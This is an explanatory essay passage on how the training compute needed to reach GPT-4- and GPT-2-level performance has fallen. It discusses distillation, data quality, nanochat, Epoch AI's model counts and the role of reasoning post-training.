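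Meta and DeepSeek both used models to help train other models. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter Llama to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the stage after the main run on ordinary text, so the 70-billion-parameter model's figure of 6.3e24 FLOP excludes some of the compute that contributed to its scores. Meta also used Llama 2 to assess which web pages were good enough for Llama 3's training text. DeepSeek used a reasoning model from its R1 series to write solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It used an earlier general model to write answers on other subjects, and people then checked those answers.

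This help came during post-training, too late to explain most of DeepSeek-V3's result. Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor-hours. In DeepSeek's tests of both models before that stage, its own scored 87.1 per cent on MMLU, against 84.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 61.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 49.0. But DeepSeek may have benefited from larger models earlier. By 2024 people had posted many answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the web, and anyone who trained on recent web pages would have picked up some of them. DeepSeek hasn't published its training text, so outsiders can't measure this effect.

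To help separate the effect of better methods from that of better data, we can compare how well the Llama and DeepSeek-V3 base models predicted text from the Pile, a public collection of books, articles, web pages and code. DeepSeek's report gives Llama's loss as 0.542 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V3's as 0.548, about 1 per cent higher. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting compute elevenfold at this scale should raise the loss by about 2 per cent. DeepSeek's methods therefore seem to have made up roughly half of that gap, equivalent to cutting compute about threefold. This estimate is crude, because the formula was fitted to different text and becomes unreliable near the lowest achievable loss, but it suggests that much of the elevenfold compute saving on exams and mathematics came from training text that suited those subjects.

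A smaller experiment by DeepSeek also found that models with almost the same loss can have different test scores. The company trained two versions of a model that uses about 21 billion parameters per token, and trained one of them to predict an extra token ahead. The extra prediction barely changed the loss on the Pile (from 0.658 to 0.657) but raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent.

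Google trained PaLM in 2022 with 2.5e24 FLOP, about three quarters as much as DeepSeek-V3, and reported 69.3 per cent on MMLU. PaLM had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, so Google could have done somewhat better with the same compute even then. Chinchilla, which had fewer parameters and more text, scored 67.6 per cent with about a quarter of PaLM's compute. Neither model was near GPT-4's level. With the methods and data that companies had in 2022, matching GPT-4 probably took much more than DeepSeek-V3's 3.3e24 FLOP, though nobody knows whether it took the full 2e25.

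Scher makes a related distinction between catching up and progress at the frontier. Catching up is easy to measure, since it only requires knowing how much compute each model used to reach a score that another model had already reached. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing what older methods could have achieved with more compute, and usually nobody has run that experiment. Catching up may be faster because a working model proves that the goal is possible and shows competitors what to aim for. But it may be slower if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier and better algorithms therefore matter more there.

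Dario Amodei has stated that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without involving "a larger or more expensive model", at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. The model scored 59.4 per cent on GPQA, 18 points above the January 2024 version of GPT-4. This shows that a company could improve on GPT-4 without copying a larger model, but not that it could have matched GPT-4 cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6e25 FLOP, based only on the model's benchmark scores.

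### GPT-2's level for $73

GPT-2 offers a longer test of how far a threshold can fall. Andrej Karpathy, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), calculated what the original run cost from its hardware:

32 processors × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat slightly outscored GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, after about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. This was much cheaper than in October 2025, when nanochat needed about 12 hours at $24 an hour to beat GPT-2 (Willison 2025, *nanochat*). By 5 February 2026, nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* showed a time of 2.76 hours.

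Training costs have fallen more than training compute because processors also became cheaper. Nanochat's three-hour run on eight H100s could have used at most 8.7e19 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, less than a tenth of the 1e21 usually given for GPT-2. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 40 in the 600-fold cost saving to better algorithms and data, which reduced the number of operations needed. That would put nanochat's run at about 2.5e19 FLOP and its utilisation at 29 per cent, which is plausible.

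If the factor of 40 is right, people with nanochat's methods and data could have trained a model of GPT-2's standard in 2019 for around $1,000. At 30 per cent utilisation, BlueGene/L would have needed less than three days instead of 105. So GPT-2's training compute, like GPT-4's, was not a fixed threshold.

Byrnes's factor of 8 for data would have been the hardest to achieve in 2019. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages chosen by a program trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B. Nobody could have made that collection in the same way then, although enough people working by hand might have put together something similar. The educational pages also suit the tests, which cover knowledge and reasoning.

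In a related contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small transformer to a fixed loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible, starting from code for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun. The records show how much a determined group can gain without a larger computer, but some of the gain comes from making one particular machine work faster. Byrnes mentions a record that cut the time by 9 per cent just by updating a software library. METR also warns that training at this size probably differs a lot from training a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

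### How common GPT-4-scale training became

Some companies matched GPT-4 with less training compute, while others used as much as GPT-4 or more. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. They came from about a dozen developers, including Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that might have reached that threshold.

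The threshold is half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and many of the estimates are weak. Epoch AI estimates training compute for 25 of the 33 models. Apart from GPT-4, 15 of these are at or above GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, is at 4.6e26 FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's figure.

For many closed models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which had an unusually efficient design, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24. A count based partly on such estimates can therefore include models that scored well with less compute than expected. The count also leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which reached GPT-4 level with a smaller training run, so there are more GPT-4-level models than GPT-4-sized runs.

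Few newer counts exist. Epoch AI's list still had 33 entries in late 2026 and included no models from that year, so it is out of date and doesn't show that companies stopped training such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

In December 2025, Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size a month, or about one every 32 hours. OpenAI reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. A run that once needed a new kind of supercomputer is now small enough to use as an experiment. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double Atlanta's rate by the end of 2026, and another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to pass 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

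### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reasoning training

Each main version of GPT up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

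Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, the main run on ordinary text, as for post-training, all the training that follows. Around September 2024 they began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Developers train models to do this largely with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the compute for post-training had become at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, at a small fraction of the cost.

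Epoch AI illustrates the change with round numbers. A company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the original total. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI gives several likely reasons why it didn't. Reasoning training needs many experiments, which take longer and cost more with a large model because the model has to write out attempts at every problem. It also needs a large supply of good problems, which take time to design. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore seems to have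 pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Including experiments, it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, an estimate based on the model's benchmark scores. One commenter on Scher's post assumes about 2e26. The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 rests on good inferences about OpenAI's hardware, methods and timetable, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

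The evidence for the effect of reasoning itself is clearer. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning on and 41 with it off. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a reasoning model from September 2025, scored 65.9, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8e24 FLOP. GPT-4 used more than five times as much compute but scored between 20 and 25, according to Scher's table. Better data and other methods account for part of that difference.

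Pretraining compute is a much poorer guide to ability than it was in 2023. Because reasoning models also use a lot of compute when answering, Epoch AI does not estimate their training compute from their scores. Part of the cost now comes from answering each question rather than from training, so two models with equal training compute and equal scores may differ greatly in what they cost to use.

Reasoning training may still have depended on large base models. Epoch AI suggests that this training would have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2 and became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning helped a 1-billion-parameter model with school maths, but the result would have been too weak to persuade many companies to give up larger pretraining runs.

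Developers could not keep improving models for long by adding only a little post-training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and each further tripling would then nearly triple the whole budget. OpenAI had already increased post-training compute quickly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* reports the company's statement that o3 took ten times the compute of o1. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

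### The models of 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its training compute is unknown, and Epoch AI's list of large models has no estimate for it, so there is no good way yet to check that prediction. The list has no figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon either. These models are far more capable than GPT-4, and the data centres of 2026 could have supported much larger training runs, but we can't infer the size of the models' training runs from either fact. A company could have used the extra hardware for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, experiments or serving customers.

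Training compute is easier to estimate for open models when their developers publish the number of parameters and tokens. Trinity Large, released in 2026, took 1.3e24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Even for these models, the 6ND figure covers only pretraining. Developers publish little about post-training compute, which was too small to matter in 2023 but may now be a large part of the total.
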